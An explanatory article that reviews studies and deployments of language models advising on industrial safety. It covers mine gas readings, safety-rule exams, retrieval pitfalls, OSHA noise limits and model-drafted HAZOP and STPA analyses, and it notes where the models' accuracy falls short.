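# The reliability of language-model advice on industrial hazards and emergencies

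## What people ask of language models in dangerous workplaces

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes an answer piece by piece. A chatbot is a language model with a conversational interface. Miners, safety officers, plant operators and emergency crews now ask these programs about gas readings, safety rules, accident risks and what to do when something goes wrong. Some use a general chatbot on a phone, while others use a system their employer has connected to its own manuals and sensors. Their reliability varies a lot by task, and a model that quotes a regulation correctly may still misjudge a set of gas readings.

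Take an underground coal mine where the fixed alarms sound at 1% methane, at 30 parts per million of carbon monoxide, or when oxygen falls below 19.5%. A supervisor's handheld detector shows 0.8% methane, 24 parts per million of carbon monoxide and 19.8% oxygen. All three readings were better an hour ago, and no alarm has sounded. The supervisor types the numbers into a chatbot and asks whether the crew may stay. (The case and its figures are invented.)

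The answer is yes if each reading is only compared with its own limit, but carbon monoxide that rises while oxygen falls can be an early sign that coal is heating up out of sight, and the extra methane may mean that the ventilation is weakening. An experienced supervisor would want to know the cause before letting work continue. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 60 hazard scenarios. The models were almost perfect when a single sensor had passed its limit, but they gave no precautionary warning when several readings were raised and each was still below its limit. All five models are older than the best models of late 2026, so the result is good evidence that this failure happens but weak evidence of how often it happens now.

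### How close the answer is to an action

What a wrong answer costs depends a good deal on what happens next, and on whether anyone has time to check.

Of the requests people make, looking up a rule leaves the most time to check the answer. *基于LoRA微调与RAG融合的煤矿专业大模型应用关键技术*, by Qin, Fu and colleagues, describes a coal-mine model that answers from one mine's own manual on ventilation, gas, dust and fire, including the details of cutting the power and withdrawing people. The system searches the documents before it answers, a technique called retrieval, and a reader who doubts the answer can check it in the same manual.

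People also use language models to prepare risk assessments before work starts. The American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) published one practitioner's account of drafting policies and training outlines with the free version of ChatGPT, which cut some three-day jobs to one day. Risk & Insurance's *EHS Professionals Share How They Are Using AI to Make Workplaces Safer* describes a specialist at Kuwait Oil Company who used Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT together to find patterns in the company's accident data. (EHS stands for environment, health and safety.) *HARNESS* (2025) presents a system that searches past records to forecast hazards in high-risk work for the US Department of Energy. Somebody normally reads such a draft before a crew relies on it, but this review helps less when the draft omits a hazard, because nothing on the page prompts the reader to think of it.

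Monitoring sensors or cameras differs because nobody asks the model a question each time. In *From 3D Perception to Safety Reasoning* (2026), a language model receives a continuously updated description of an underground mine, including where things are and how they move, and looks for dangers that a layer of fixed rules does not cover. A monitor like this can make thousands of judgments in a shift, so even a small error rate produces many errors.

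In an emergency, people have minutes at most to act on advice. First responders to chemical spills in the United States rely on a printed Emergency Response Guidebook, and *ChEmREF* (2025) tested whether six models could help with that job. The supervisor's gas question is also an emergency question, even though it reads like a rule lookup, because the crew will stay or leave based on the reply.

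Of the tasks people give language models, proposing control actions comes closest to operating the machinery. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes language-model agents that draft a recovery plan after a plant fault. Separate software checks the plan against operating limits and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe operations) before it runs. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes an assistant for programming industrial controllers that has four levels of access. At the lowest level it only writes text, and at the highest its code goes to the controller once an engineer explicitly confirms. Most control rooms are far from allowing that. Language models there currently work best as a backup assistant, according to *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026).

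### Deployments and adoption

DeepRB, one of the better documented deployments in mining, is used at a coal mine in Inner Mongolia to help prevent rockbursts, the sudden and violent failure of coal or rock under stress. It answers engineers' questions, analyses seismic events and drafts a daily risk report, while specialists make the final decisions. Cao, Yang and colleagues built it on Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, and describe it in *Construction and Application of a Knowledge-Augmented Large-Scale Model for Rockburst Vertical Zones* (2026).

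When the floor of a main roadway was swelling upwards, technicians followed DeepRB's answers and blasted both roof and floor to relieve the stress, and the swelling fell from about 0.2 metres to almost nothing. This is encouraging, but it is the developers' own account of a single case, with no untreated roadway for comparison, and experienced engineers might well have chosen the same treatment. The developers also compare DeepRB with general chatbots, but the reply printed for GPT-5 on how to prevent high-energy seismic events repeats, word for word, its reply on why the floor swelled. This looks like a copying mistake, and it makes the comparison poor evidence that DeepRB does better than GPT-5.

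*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes the other deployment, a vendor's assistant that helps engineers at two gas power plants trace why a turbine shut itself down. Fu and Gabriel work for the vendor, GE Vernova, which makes the plants' control systems. Fixed software finds the relevant control logic. The language model only interprets questions that simple rules cannot and explains the result. The assistant can read plant data but cannot change anything in the plant. Fu and Gabriel give no figures on whether operators now work faster or the plants run better.

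It is hard to tell how common these uses are, because software vendors helped produce most of the surveys. The most useful is probably Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council's *The Safety Shift* (2026), which surveyed 1,053 US safety leaders in February and March. Of these, 20% reported extensive use of AI in their safety programmes, 62% reported moderate or limited use, and 16% were piloting or exploring it. Wolters Kluwer sells safety software. The survey also covered every kind of AI, so a camera that detects missing helmets counts the same as a chatbot.

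Other figures range from one in ten to nearly everyone:

- Cority's *State of EHS+ Technology* (2026), also from a software vendor, says that 95% of 2,000 senior leaders reported AI use outside approved systems by their teams or frontline workers. This measures what leaders believe about their staff, and Cority sells the approved kind of system.
- NAEM's *The State of AI In EHS & Sustainability* (2026), from an association of safety and environmental managers, puts adoption at 94%. It drew on 109 companies, and Cority sponsored it.
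- In Britain only one in ten safety professionals said they actively use AI, in a survey by the training provider Astutis that FMJ's *Safety professionals warn of AI over-reliance risk as adoption accelerates* reported.

3E, another vendor, reports from the NAEM survey that 94% use AI to find and compile information and 81% use it to summarise regulations and guidance. Fewer than 5% use it to automate compliance monitoring or to predict environmental incidents. The documented use is therefore mostly looking up rules, although workers with private chatbot accounts can ask about anything and, judging by Cority's figure, many workers have one.

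### How a model produces an answer

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. For example, after the words "all readings are below their limits, so the crew may", "stay" might get a probability of 70% and "continue" 20%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens.

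These probabilities come from training. Developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in its training text. They then train it further on answers that people or other programs have graded. The model's answers are right as often as they are in large part because true statements are often likely continuations. Many current models also write out their reasoning at length before they reply, and can search documents or run calculations, which helps a good deal on hard questions.

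Unless someone has connected the model to the mine's sensors, it has only the three typed numbers and whatever its training text contained about gas in general. The same process produces smooth wording whether the content is right or wrong, so readers can't use the wording to tell which it is. Cao and colleagues argue against using general models directly in rockburst prevention partly because they readily produce professional-sounding content that is wrong.

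Before building their current system, Fu and Gabriel tried a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, on a 6,979-page printout of a turbine's control diagrams. The output for individual pages looked plausible, so they processed the whole document. When they compared the results with the control system's own records, only 51% of the connections reported by the model, Qwen 3.5-397B, matched a real one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure was 24% on a sample of 100 pages. Both are 2026-era models, and reading dense diagrams is harder for them than answering in prose, so the percentages do not carry over to the gas question. But there too, how plausible the output looks is a poor guide to how much of it is right.

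### The protections already in place

Dangerous workplaces had layers of protection long before chatbots. A fixed gas detector sounds an alarm when the concentration in the air reaches a set limit, and in some installations it also cuts the power. Written procedures specify who does what at each gas reading. Trained people carry them out, and some have the authority to withdraw a crew on suspicion alone. Chemical plants and refineries also have safety instrumented systems, which use independent sensors, logic and valves to shut a process down when it reaches a set limit.

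In October 2025, automatic protective logic shut down a gas turbine at one of Fu and Gabriel's sites. The controller had commanded a valve to move from 100 to 40, but the valve's measured position stayed near 97. The controller evaluates its logical formulas every few tens of milliseconds, and a short one becomes true when command and position disagree in this way and certain other conditions hold. The same inputs always give the same result. Engineers later used the shutdown to try out the language-model assistant, which had played no part in it.

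Fixed rules only catch what their designers thought of. The supervisor's three readings set off none of the mine's alarms. Advice from a language model could help in such cases, provided the model does more than check the readings against the alarm limits again.

A chatbot's confident yes could also lead an uneasy supervisor to leave a crew where it is instead of pulling it out. In *The Safety Shift*, 51% of safety leaders named overreliance on AI at the expense of human judgment as a concern, more than chose any other. Evaluations should therefore compare the mine with its existing alarms, procedures and people to the same mine with a chatbot added. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing industrial advice from language models, states that a good result on its tests does not replace operator training, functional-safety assessment or a HAZOP, a structured review in which a team examines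 what would happen if each flow, pressure or temperature in a plant went wrong.

### What counts as reliable

Reliability is the rate of acceptable answers on a stated task under stated conditions, weighted by the harm each error does. A percentage means very little without a stated task. DeepRB scored 93.01% on 4,478 multiple-choice questions about rockbursts, compared with 90.71% for the general model it is built on. The 93% is not a success rate for telling technicians where to blast, because that is a different task from picking the best of several options.

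For a model that watches readings, two kinds of error matter. A missed hazard is a real danger that the model fails to report, and the miss rate is the share of real dangers that go unreported. A false alarm is a warning about a danger that is not there, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe readings that set one off. Suppose a monitor has a rate of 5% for both, and that 100 of 100,000 readings are dangerous:

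| | Monitor warns | Monitor stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 dangerous readings | 95 | 5 (missed hazards) |
| 99,900 safe readings | 4,995 (false alarms) | 94,905 |

Of the monitor's 5,090 warnings, 95 (1.9%) are real. This share is low almost entirely because danger is rare, so the false alarms from 5% of safe readings far outnumber the real warnings from 95% of dangerous ones. For half of the warnings to be real at the same miss rate, the monitor could give only one false alarm in about 1,050 safe readings.

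Accuracy alone is misleading here. The monitor is right on 95% of readings, whereas a broken one that never warns about anything is right on 99.9% of them but misses all 100 dangers. Weighting errors by harm ranks the working monitor above the broken one. If a missed danger does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop, the working monitor's errors add up to 9,995 units of harm (5,000 from misses and 4,995 from false alarms), and the broken one's add up to 100,000. Each site has to judge the weights for itself, and the calculation optimistically assumes that people respond to the thousandth false alarm as they did to the first.

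If the existing alarms already catch 90 of the 100 dangers, a monitor that catches 95 adds between 5 and 10, depending on how many dangers both miss. Iqbal's results suggest the lower end of that range for the models in that test, which did well on the readings that a fixed alarm would catch anyway. In that case, the monitor would catch about 5 extra dangers and raise 4,995 false alarms, or roughly a thousand for each extra danger caught.

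## Answering questions about safety rules and procedures

Language models do well in exams on safety rules. GPT-4o passed professional safety exams in 2024, and the best models of 2025 beat most students in a mining course. Scores drop when a question has no answer options, when the model must apply a rule to a particular job, or when the full answer is spread across several sections of a regulation. Giving the model the right documents helps a lot, but the search for those documents can fail in ways a reader won't notice.

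### Exam results

In one of the first tests, *The risks of using ChatGPT to obtain common safety-related information and advice*, Oviedo-Trespalacios, Peden and colleagues (2023) reviewed ChatGPT 3.5's advice on nine topics, from supervising children around water to fatigue when operating heavy machinery. They found incorrect or potentially harmful statements, and too much emphasis on what individuals should do for themselves. For example, a tired machine operator might get tips on sleeping better when the real problem is the shift roster. Nine cases are too few to establish an error rate, and OpenAI has since replaced that model.

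Certification exams give a rough measure of how often models answer safety questions correctly. In *Responsible AI in Construction Safety*, Sammour, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 385 multiple-choice questions from three US safety certification exams, with 55 questions in each of seven areas. GPT-4o averaged 84.6% and GPT-3.5 averaged 73.8%, against a pass mark of about 60%. Both models scored lowest in science and mathematics and in emergency response and fire prevention. Scores also varied with how the researchers set out the prompt, from 64% to 78% for GPT-3.5 and from 81% to 89% for GPT-4o.

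These certificates require work experience as well as a pass in the exam, so a pass alone was never meant to show that someone can keep a site safe.

In *Coal Mining Question Answering with LLMs*, Rivera, Moore and Robinson (2024) collected 500 questions from regulations, manuals and incident reports. On questions with a definite answer, ChatGPT scored 72%, Claude 2 scored 74% and GPT-4 scored 78%. All three gained 12 or 13 points when the researchers replaced each question with a series of narrower prompts. For a question about methane, the first prompt asked for all gas-detection protocols, the next told the model to focus on methane, and the last asked what to do when methane exceeds its threshold. Whoever writes such prompts already knows what a good answer should contain, so some of the gain probably comes from that person's knowledge. The scores for open-ended questions are weaker evidence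 because GPT-4 graded the answers, including its own.

In a more recent mining study at the University of the Philippines, *Human-Referenced Evaluation of Large Language Models...* (Arranz, 2026), eight models answered 100 questions from an introductory course and were compared with 100 students who had taken the course assessment. ChatGPT 5 averaged 79.0, Gemini 2.5 averaged 78.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 77.3, while the student mean was 68.5. Gemini 1.0, from December 2023, averaged only 50.7, so progress was fast. The questions covered seven topics, ranging from prospecting to mining law and rehabilitation, but ventilation and safety had no separate topic. The result shows that these models can answer introductory mining questions fairly well, but it gives little information about how they would handle a question about gas.

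### Recalling a rule and applying it

A safety officer who asks about a rule usually wants to know what it means for the job at hand. Several tests suggest that models are worse at explaining this than at stating facts. In *Beyond structured knowledge* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), eight specialists rated GPT-4o's answers, collected in February 2025, to 60 questions on geological hazards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers averaged about 0.8 for basic facts, mechanisms and regional differences, but 0.59 for open-ended tasks such as planning for a scenario. The specialists agreed less with each other on the more subjective tasks, so the 0.59 is less reliable.

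A small comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity on electrical, mechanical and fire safety found a similar pattern. Three evaluators gave the chatbots 89% on basic knowledge, 79% on applied reasoning and 69% on questions about images. Scores were highest for fire safety (87%) and lowest for electrical safety (71%). Incomplete answers were a bigger problem than inaccurate ones. The comparison used only nine prompts, three of each type, so one awkward question could noticeably change any of these figures.

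Arranz, however, found no significant difference between recall and application questions for seven of the eight models. The multiple-choice format may explain this, since a model choosing among four answers does not have to work out which considerations matter.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based HSE Compliance Assessment*, separated the steps more carefully. (HSE stands for health, safety and environment.) Their 1,020 questions, which GPT-4o drafted and two experts checked, draw on regulations, court cases, safety exams and videos of fieldwork. Each question tests one of four steps that lawyers use:

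- spotting the issue (a worker's noise exposure may be too high)
- recalling the rule (the legal limit for that noise level)
- applying it (comparing the worker's hours with the limit)
- reaching a conclusion (the worker must stop, or the employer must reduce the noise)

The 12 models answered about 90% of questions correctly when given answer options. Without options, they scored about 70% on a different scale, which measured how closely each free answer resembled the correct option. A correct answer can lose marks on this scale for unusual wording, so the true drop may be smaller. Still, recalling the rule was the weakest of the four steps without options, at 61%, compared with 67% for applying it. This suggests that multiple-choice exams also overstate how well the models recall rules, because the correct rule is already among the options.

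Small error rates also add up over the four steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored between 91% and 97% on each step alone. If its errors were independent, it would get all four right about 77% of the time. When it had to pick the one option with correct reasoning at every step, it scored 68%. The two tests differ, so the 9-point gap may not mean much, but both figures are far below what a user would expect from the single-step scores.

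Sammour and colleagues examined 42 answers to the questions that were hardest for the models to find the causes of errors. They attributed 38% of the errors to missing knowledge, 31% to flawed reasoning, 24% to losing track of details in the question and 7% to arithmetic. One question was how far a worker would fall before the safety line began to stop the fall, with the line anchored above the point where it attaches to the harness. The model recalled the relevant terms correctly, but gave the answer for the more common case, in which both points are at the same height.

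### A worked example: noise at 95 decibels

Under the noise standard of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a worker may spend eight hours a day at 90 dBA, six hours at 92 dBA and four hours at 95 dBA. (The "A" means that the meter weights the sound roughly as the human ear does.) AIHA's *Allowable Exposure Time*, from an association of occupational-health specialists, gives the rule as a formula, where L is the sound level and T the permitted hours:

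T = 8 / 2^((L − 90) / 5)

At 95 dBA, the exponent is (95 − 90) / 5 = 1, so T = 8 / 2 = 4 hours. Every extra 5 decibels halves the time.

So far this takes only recall and a little arithmetic. Applying the rule to a real shift also means calculating the noise dose. OSHA's *Noise Exposure Computation* gives the dose in percent as D = 100 × C / T, where C is the hours worked at a given level and T is the hours allowed at that level. Six hours at 95 dBA gives 100 × 6 / 4 = 150%, which is over the 100% limit. If the level changes during the shift, the employer adds the doses for each period. Three hours at 95 dBA and four hours at 90 dBA give 75% + 50% = 125%, so the shift is over the limit even though each period is within its own. Checking each period separately is much the same mistake as the models made when they compared each gas reading only with its own alarm.

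In 2024, risk scientist Benjamin Roberts and other researchers uploaded OSHA's noise and silica standards to ChatGPT 3.5 and several versions of Meta's Llama, then asked the chatbots questions about them. Four reviewers graded the answers on a four-point scale. ChatGPT averaged 3.15 on noise and 3.64 on silica. The Llama versions scored between 1.67 and 2.27 on noise and between 2 and 2.86 on silica. Rutkowski (2024) reported these results in *How Good Are Chatbots at Summarizing OEHS Regulations?* (OEHS stands for occupational and environmental health and safety.)

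When the researchers asked how long employees can be exposed to 95 decibels, ChatGPT gave a long reply that didn't include the answer. It had access to the standard, so a missing document can't explain the failure. The test doesn't show whether the model failed to find the table, misread it or made a mistake in a later step. A current model should do the arithmetic easily if retrieval supplies the right table.

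### Retrieval and where it fails

A retrieval system first collects documents and splits them into passages. When someone asks a question, the system searches for the passages that seem most relevant and adds them to the model's input with the question. The model then writes an answer and cites the passages. *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (Singh, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for factory workers, built from OSHA rules, government safety alerts and the manuals of three machines. Each step can go wrong, and an early mistake usually carries through to the answer.

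**Collecting the documents.** An old edition of a safety rule looks almost exactly like the current one. A search for the noise standard returns the current text along with two older editions from the US government's archive, GovInfo's *Title 29 CFR 1910.95* from 2002 and another from GovInfo (2018). Using an old edition does no harm for noise, because the limit at 95 dBA has stayed the same. It would do harm for silica dust, because OSHA lowered that limit in 2016 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre, about half the previous limit for general industry. A system with an older copy in its files could give about twice the current limit and cite a genuine OSHA document for it.

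The wrong jurisdiction is just as easy to pick up. US mines have their own regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, so a miner who gets an OSHA answer has the wrong law even where the number happens to match. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research agency, also recommends a stricter limit that is not law. Its formula starts from 85 decibels and halves the time with every 3:

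T = 8 / 2^((95 − 85) / 3) ≈ 0.79 hours, or about 48 minutes

The answer therefore differs by a factor of five depending on the source. Some sources also confuse the OSHA and NIOSH rules. AIHA's page for the NIOSH calculation describes the OSHA rule (90 decibels with a 5-decibel step) but prints the NIOSH formula below it.

Software first has to turn each page into plain text, which often garbles tables. The noise table allows 1½ hours at 102 dBA, but in plain text taken from the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, that entry becomes "112". In the machine-read text of a scanned copy from the National Academies, the duration column is missing its entries for four and three hours. A program that matches the two columns in order would pair 95 dBA with two hours. This error happens to be on the safe side, but most people would accept two hours more readily than 112.

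Splitting a long document into pieces can also separate a rule from its exceptions, and this is more likely when a system splits at a fixed length. Singh and colleagues split documents at chapter and subchapter headings to keep related instructions together.

A keyword search looks for passages that share words with the question. A semantic search converts the question and the passages into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, which often finds the right text even when the wording differs. Singh and colleagues compared six search methods in 24 set-ups, using GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on 60 questions about an industrial robot. Averaged over the other settings, accuracy ranged from 50% with the worst search method to 77% with the two best. Returning seven passages instead of three raised accuracy only from 67% to 68%. The best single set-up, GPT-5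 mini with keyword search and seven passages, reached 86.66%.

Exceptions are especially hard to find because they often sit in another section under different words. *BifrostRAG* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the US construction rules. A warning line is a rope that marks the approach to a roof edge, and a personal fall arrest system is a harness and line that stop a fall. The question is whether a crew may use the two together for all types of leading-edge work, where the edge moves as they build. The answer is no, but reaching it requires reading four provisions. The general rule for leading edges omits warning lines, and the section it refers to for alternative plans does not permit them either. Another provision allows the combination, but only for roofing work on low-slope roofs. The provision on precast concrete also omits it.

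Singh and colleagues instructed the model to use only the retrieved passages. Such an instruction helps but does not guarantee that the model will comply. Sammour and colleagues warn that models do not always give retrieved text priority over what they learned in training. Models also tend to make less use of material in the middle of a long input, so a passage there may not affect the answer.

A citation can be genuine and still fail to support the answer. If the search returns only the low-slope provision in Zhang and colleagues' example, the model may well answer yes and cite it. A foreman who opens the link will find the exact combination he asked about, and will have to read the whole sentence to see that the provision applies only to roofing.

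### How much retrieval helps

Zhang and colleagues measured the gain with 93 questions about US construction rules, each of which needs several sections to answer. A construction safety expert helped write most of the questions and marked the sections that each answer required. All four systems used GPT-4o:

| System | Cited sections that were correct | Required sections that were cited |
| --- | --- | --- |
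| GPT-4o without documents | 25.8% | 40.7% |
| Neo4j's graph-based retrieval | 71.4% | 50.8% |
| OpenAI's standard retrieval | 91.1% | 69.5% |
| BifrostRAG | 92.8% | 85.5% |

Without documents to consult, GPT-4o invented section numbers and gave false information. Standard retrieval fixed most of these errors, but about 9% of the citations were still wrong and about 30% of the required sections were missing. The missing sections are probably the more serious problem, because readers rarely notice an omission.

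BifrostRAG, the researchers' own system, closes about half of that gap. It maps the references between sections, and after the first search it follows them until none are left. It also links sections that use the same terms. Neo4j's system also uses a map of the text, but it needs close matches in wording. When asked about precautions on a steep roof with areas of rot, it returned sections on wear in safety equipment.

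These scores are based on section numbers and don't measure the quality of the advice. Zhang and colleagues state that GPT-4o consistently wrote accurate answers when it had the right sections, but they give no figure for this. Wang and colleagues' results on applying rules suggest that one is needed.

Newer models can take in whole manuals, which avoids the search. In June 2026, Hamilton, Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, using GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano on 162 questions about three machines. With all the manuals in the input, 73.1% of answers were correct, compared with 65.4% for semantic search. The whole-manual approach was right in 52 cases where semantic search was wrong, and the reverse happened in 27. It cost 26 times as much, or about 12 cents a question, which seems a small price when someone's safety depends on the answer.

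More than a quarter of the answers were still marked wrong with every manual available. The researchers chose small models for their low cost, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. A better model wouldn't fix all of the errors, though, because safety manuals put a lot of information into diagrams, icons and warning labels, and text extraction loses it.

GPT-5 Pro, which graded the answers, sometimes marked the model wrong for correctly replying that the manuals did not contain the answer, because the reference answer relied on information from elsewhere. The 73.1% therefore understates how often the systems responded sensibly, by an unknown amount. It is also not comparable with the 86.66% that Singh and colleagues reported, because they used fewer questions and a wider set of documents.

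### What exam scores leave out

Unlike exam questions, many safety questions in mining have answers that differ from mine to mine. Every underground coal mine in the United States has its own approved plans for ventilation and roof control, which can be stricter than the general regulations. A model that knows every federal rule may still be wrong about when a particular crew must withdraw. The Chinese coal-mine model that Qin and colleagues built answers from one mine's own manual. This is the right approach, but testing such a system properly requires questions from that mine.

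Exam questions also supply all the facts needed to answer them. A worker might ask "How long can someone work at 95 decibels?" without giving the country, whether the workplace is a mine or a factory, or how loud the rest of the shift is. A good adviser would ask for these facts, or at least state what the answer assumes. Multiple-choice tests can't give credit for this, and Arranz told the models to give only the letter of each answer. Hamilton and colleagues suggest a second score for whether the model recognises when the documents don't settle the question. This would be a clear improvement, because models that guess have an advantage when "I cannot tell from this manual" is marked as an error.

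Finally, an exam counts every wrong answer the same. If one chatbot answered the noise question with 48 minutes and another with eight hours, both would score zero. Following the first answer would stop the work early, while following the second would expose the worker to twice the permitted dose. GPT-4o's 84.6% on the certification exams means roughly 59 wrong answers out of 385, but the score doesn't show how dangerous they were. One error that Sammour and colleagues describe concerned the temperature at which a red sprinkler head activates, which anyone can look up. Another, in the fall-distance question, overstated the fall, because a line anchored higher up tightens sooner. A worker who trusted that answer would only have left more room below than necessary. With the anchor below the attachment point, the same shortcut would understate the fall, and the worker could hit the ground.

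## Listing what could go wrong before work starts

Before a crew starts a new job or a company changes a plant, people have to look for dangers beyond those the rules already cover. Safety engineers call this search hazard analysis. It follows a fixed order, so the result depends less on what people happen to think of that day.

Language models can now fill in the worksheets in minutes, and the best current ones write entries that look like an engineer's work. In the most direct test, which used older models, at most 37% of the accident scenarios were valid. It is still unclear whether an experienced safety team overlooks fewer dangers when it uses a model.

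### How a HAZOP works

Chemical plants commonly use the HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study. The method spread through the industry after the Flixborough disaster in England, which killed 28 people, according to a guide from the UK Ministry of Defence. A team with long experience of the system goes through it piece by piece:

1. Choose one part of the plant and agree on what it should do.
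2. Combine a quantity such as flow with a guide word such as "no", "less", "more" or "reverse". "No flow" is then the deviation to examine.
3. List what could cause the deviation.
4. Work out the consequences if nothing intervenes.
5. List the existing safeguards, and recommend more if they are not enough.

The team repeats this for every guide word that makes sense, then moves to the next part of the plant.

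Take the main fan of an underground coal mine, with a back-up fan that starts automatically. For "no flow", a first list might look like this (the mine and its figures are invented):

| Cause | Consequence | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fan motor burns out | Airflow stops and methane builds up | Airflow alarm, back-up fan |
| Fan blade breaks | Airflow stops and methane builds up | Vibration alarm, back-up fan |
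| Someone switches the fan off by mistake | Airflow stops and methane builds up | Locked switch, back-up fan |

Every row is correct, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time will find no errors. But the list leaves out anything that stops both fans at once, such as a fault in a switchboard that feeds both. That omission matters more than any of the rows, because every row relies on the back-up fan.

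Suppose the main fan stops twice a year and the back-up fails to start one time in 50. The mine then loses its ventilation 2 × 1/50 = 0.04 times a year, or once in 25 years. If the switchboard shared by both fans fails once every five years, that adds 0.2 losses a year. The total is 0.24 a year, or about one every four years, and the switchboard failure, which is the missing row, accounts for five-sixths of it.

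In 2010, 29 men died at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand. The NZ Herald reported that the first explosion stopped the main fan and damaged the back-up fan, which did not start automatically. The company had put the main fan underground. New Zealand law did not specifically prohibit this, so checking the law would not have shown whether the location was safe. The Pike River Royal Commission concluded that the company should have insisted on a robust risk assessment of the proposal.

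### What models produce on their own

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (*Safety Science*, February 2026), Lee, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, a Llama model and Gemini the same prompt and the same drawing of a plant's pipes and instruments. Each model produced worksheets dozens of pages long with no human help, and the researchers compared these with a worksheet that experts had prepared.

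All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid, meaning roughly that they described something that could happen in that plant. An invalid scenario can still score high on similarity because HAZOP worksheets repeat the same phrases. For example, "high flow because the valve fails closed" is wrong, but it differs by only one word from the correct "low flow because the valve fails closed".

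Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. If its validity share was within the reported range, about 7 to 13 of those would be valid, and a reviewer would have to find and reject the rest. The validity share covers only the scenarios a model wrote down, so it doesn't measure how many the model missed. For example, the fan table above would score 100% regardless of what it left out.

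Lee and colleagues also found that the models' safeguards were heavily biased towards procedures, such as telling an operator to check something. Safety engineers normally treat these as the last resort. Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, give the usual order of preference: remove the hazard through design, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings, training and protective equipment. For the mine fan, an interlock that cuts power to the machinery when the airflow drops will still work at four in the morning, when an operator may miss an hourly airflow check. A list of several procedures can also look stronger than it is, because they can all fail together if one overworked person carries them out.

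An explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes how the refinery's safety depended on correct and timely action by operators who had inadequate procedures and a control board that displayed inaccurate information.

The models that Lee and colleagues tested are well behind the current ones. In *ChemE-as-Code*, Schweidtmann (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 design an ammonia plant in October and draft its HAZOP, which cost $11.83 in model fees. One entry notes that if the fan that draws hot gas out of a furnace stops, flames can come out of the openings and burn people on the platforms. The entry is sensible, and it lists two safeguards that are not merely instructions, a pressure alarm and an interlock that shuts off the fuel.

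Another entry about overheating in the same furnace is more impressive. The agents listed a temperature alarm but did not credit it as a safeguard, because it belonged to the control loop whose failure had caused the problem. The fan table missed this kind of shared cause.

But these are two selected entries, and no HAZOP team has reviewed the study. Elsewhere in the design, the agents missed a well-known danger, a burst tube in heat exchangers with a large pressure difference between the two sides. A second session of the same model caught the omission, but relying on this every time would be unwise because a model reviewing its own work is likely to miss some of the same hazards.

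A larger test of recent models comes from the car industry, where engineers do a similar analysis for each way a vehicle can malfunction. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 cases from real projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it should not. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,000 of the cases. The models usually named the right people at risk, but the best score for describing the chain of events was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

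In one case, the experts described a car running downhill into a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described the car hitting the vehicle ahead on a straight urban road, but mentioned neither the slope nor the distance. The distance was in the input, so the model should have included it. But the printed scenario doesn't mention a slope, so the model could hardly have known about it. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect facts that only the experts had. A chatbot would also lack relevant facts if someone described a mine to it in only two sentences.

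After listing hazards, engineers rate how serious each one is. A hazard wrongly rated as needing no special safety measures is almost as likely to go unaddressed as one that nobody listed. The models did badly at this step. When the researchers asked them to write out their reasoning first, the share of hazards that they wrongly gave this rating rose from 15% to 41%.

### Methods that look at the whole system

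A HAZOP goes through a plant part by part, but many accidents happen when every part works as designed and the combination is dangerous. Analysts can use two other methods to look for these combinations. In STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), they map who or what controls each part of a system, then work out when it would be dangerous to give each command, fail to give it, mistime it or stop it too soon. In FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method), they map the tasks that people and machines carry out, then look for ways ordinary variations in those tasks could combine to cause an accident.

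In the mine, an analyst using STPA would ask what happens if the gas monitor restores power before the fan has cleared the methane, which could occur even with both devices working perfectly.

Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out both methods alone. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept to the requested format better. Neither model reasoned about the system as a whole or built on its own earlier outputs. The second failing is serious because each step of an STPA uses the results of the one before. The slides *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), from a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describe much the same problem. ChatGPT left out the handbook's criteria until someone asked for them, then left them out again later in the chat.

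Software can deal with part of this problem. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which ordinary code creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of error. The model must either describe a danger in each slot or explain why none applies, so it can't skip one unnoticed. But the model still writes the list of controllers and commands freely. If it leaves out the gas monitor, the code creates no slots for it, and the finished table still looks complete.

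*Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation*, from the oil company Equinor, describes software that runs each equipment failure through a simulation of the plant and attaches the result to the worksheet. This should reduce impossible scenarios, the main problem in Lee and colleagues' test. It helps less with omissions, because a simulation can only run the failures it is given. Equinor still requires human review.

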